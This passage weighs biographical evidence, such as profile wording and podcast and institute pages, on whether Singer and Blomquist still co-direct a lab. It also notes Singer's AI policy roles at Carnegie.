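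In March 2025, Singer was both the lab's director and a visiting scholar at Carnegie. He later became a fellow there. A biography on the law and policy website Just Security, from before he finished his doctorate, says that he "co-founded and directs" the lab, so he kept the title of director for at least some time after becoming a fellow.

By November 2026 he had finished the doctorate and was co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative. His Carnegie profile now says only that he "co-founded" the lab. He was also the lead writer of a report on frontier AI policy for the governor of California, helped write the second International AI Safety Report, and organised unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. With that much other work, it would be unsurprising if he had stepped down.

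The missing word "directs" doesn't prove that he did, though. Blomquist's biography in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 class of doctoral fellows also says only that she "co-founded" the lab, but she was certainly a director that year. People shorten their biographies, and a Carnegie profile naturally gives more space to work at Carnegie.

Blomquist is very probably still a director of the lab, and the evidence for her is stronger than for Singer. The Oxford Internet Institute still called her "Co-founder and Director" in June 2026, though its page may have been out of date, since Just Security was using the same sentence about her by December 2024. But London Futurists gave her the same title in their later episode, when she was still working on her doctorate at Oxford. She may now be the only director, because Singer could have left the role at any time between his promotion at Carnegie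 and November 2026.
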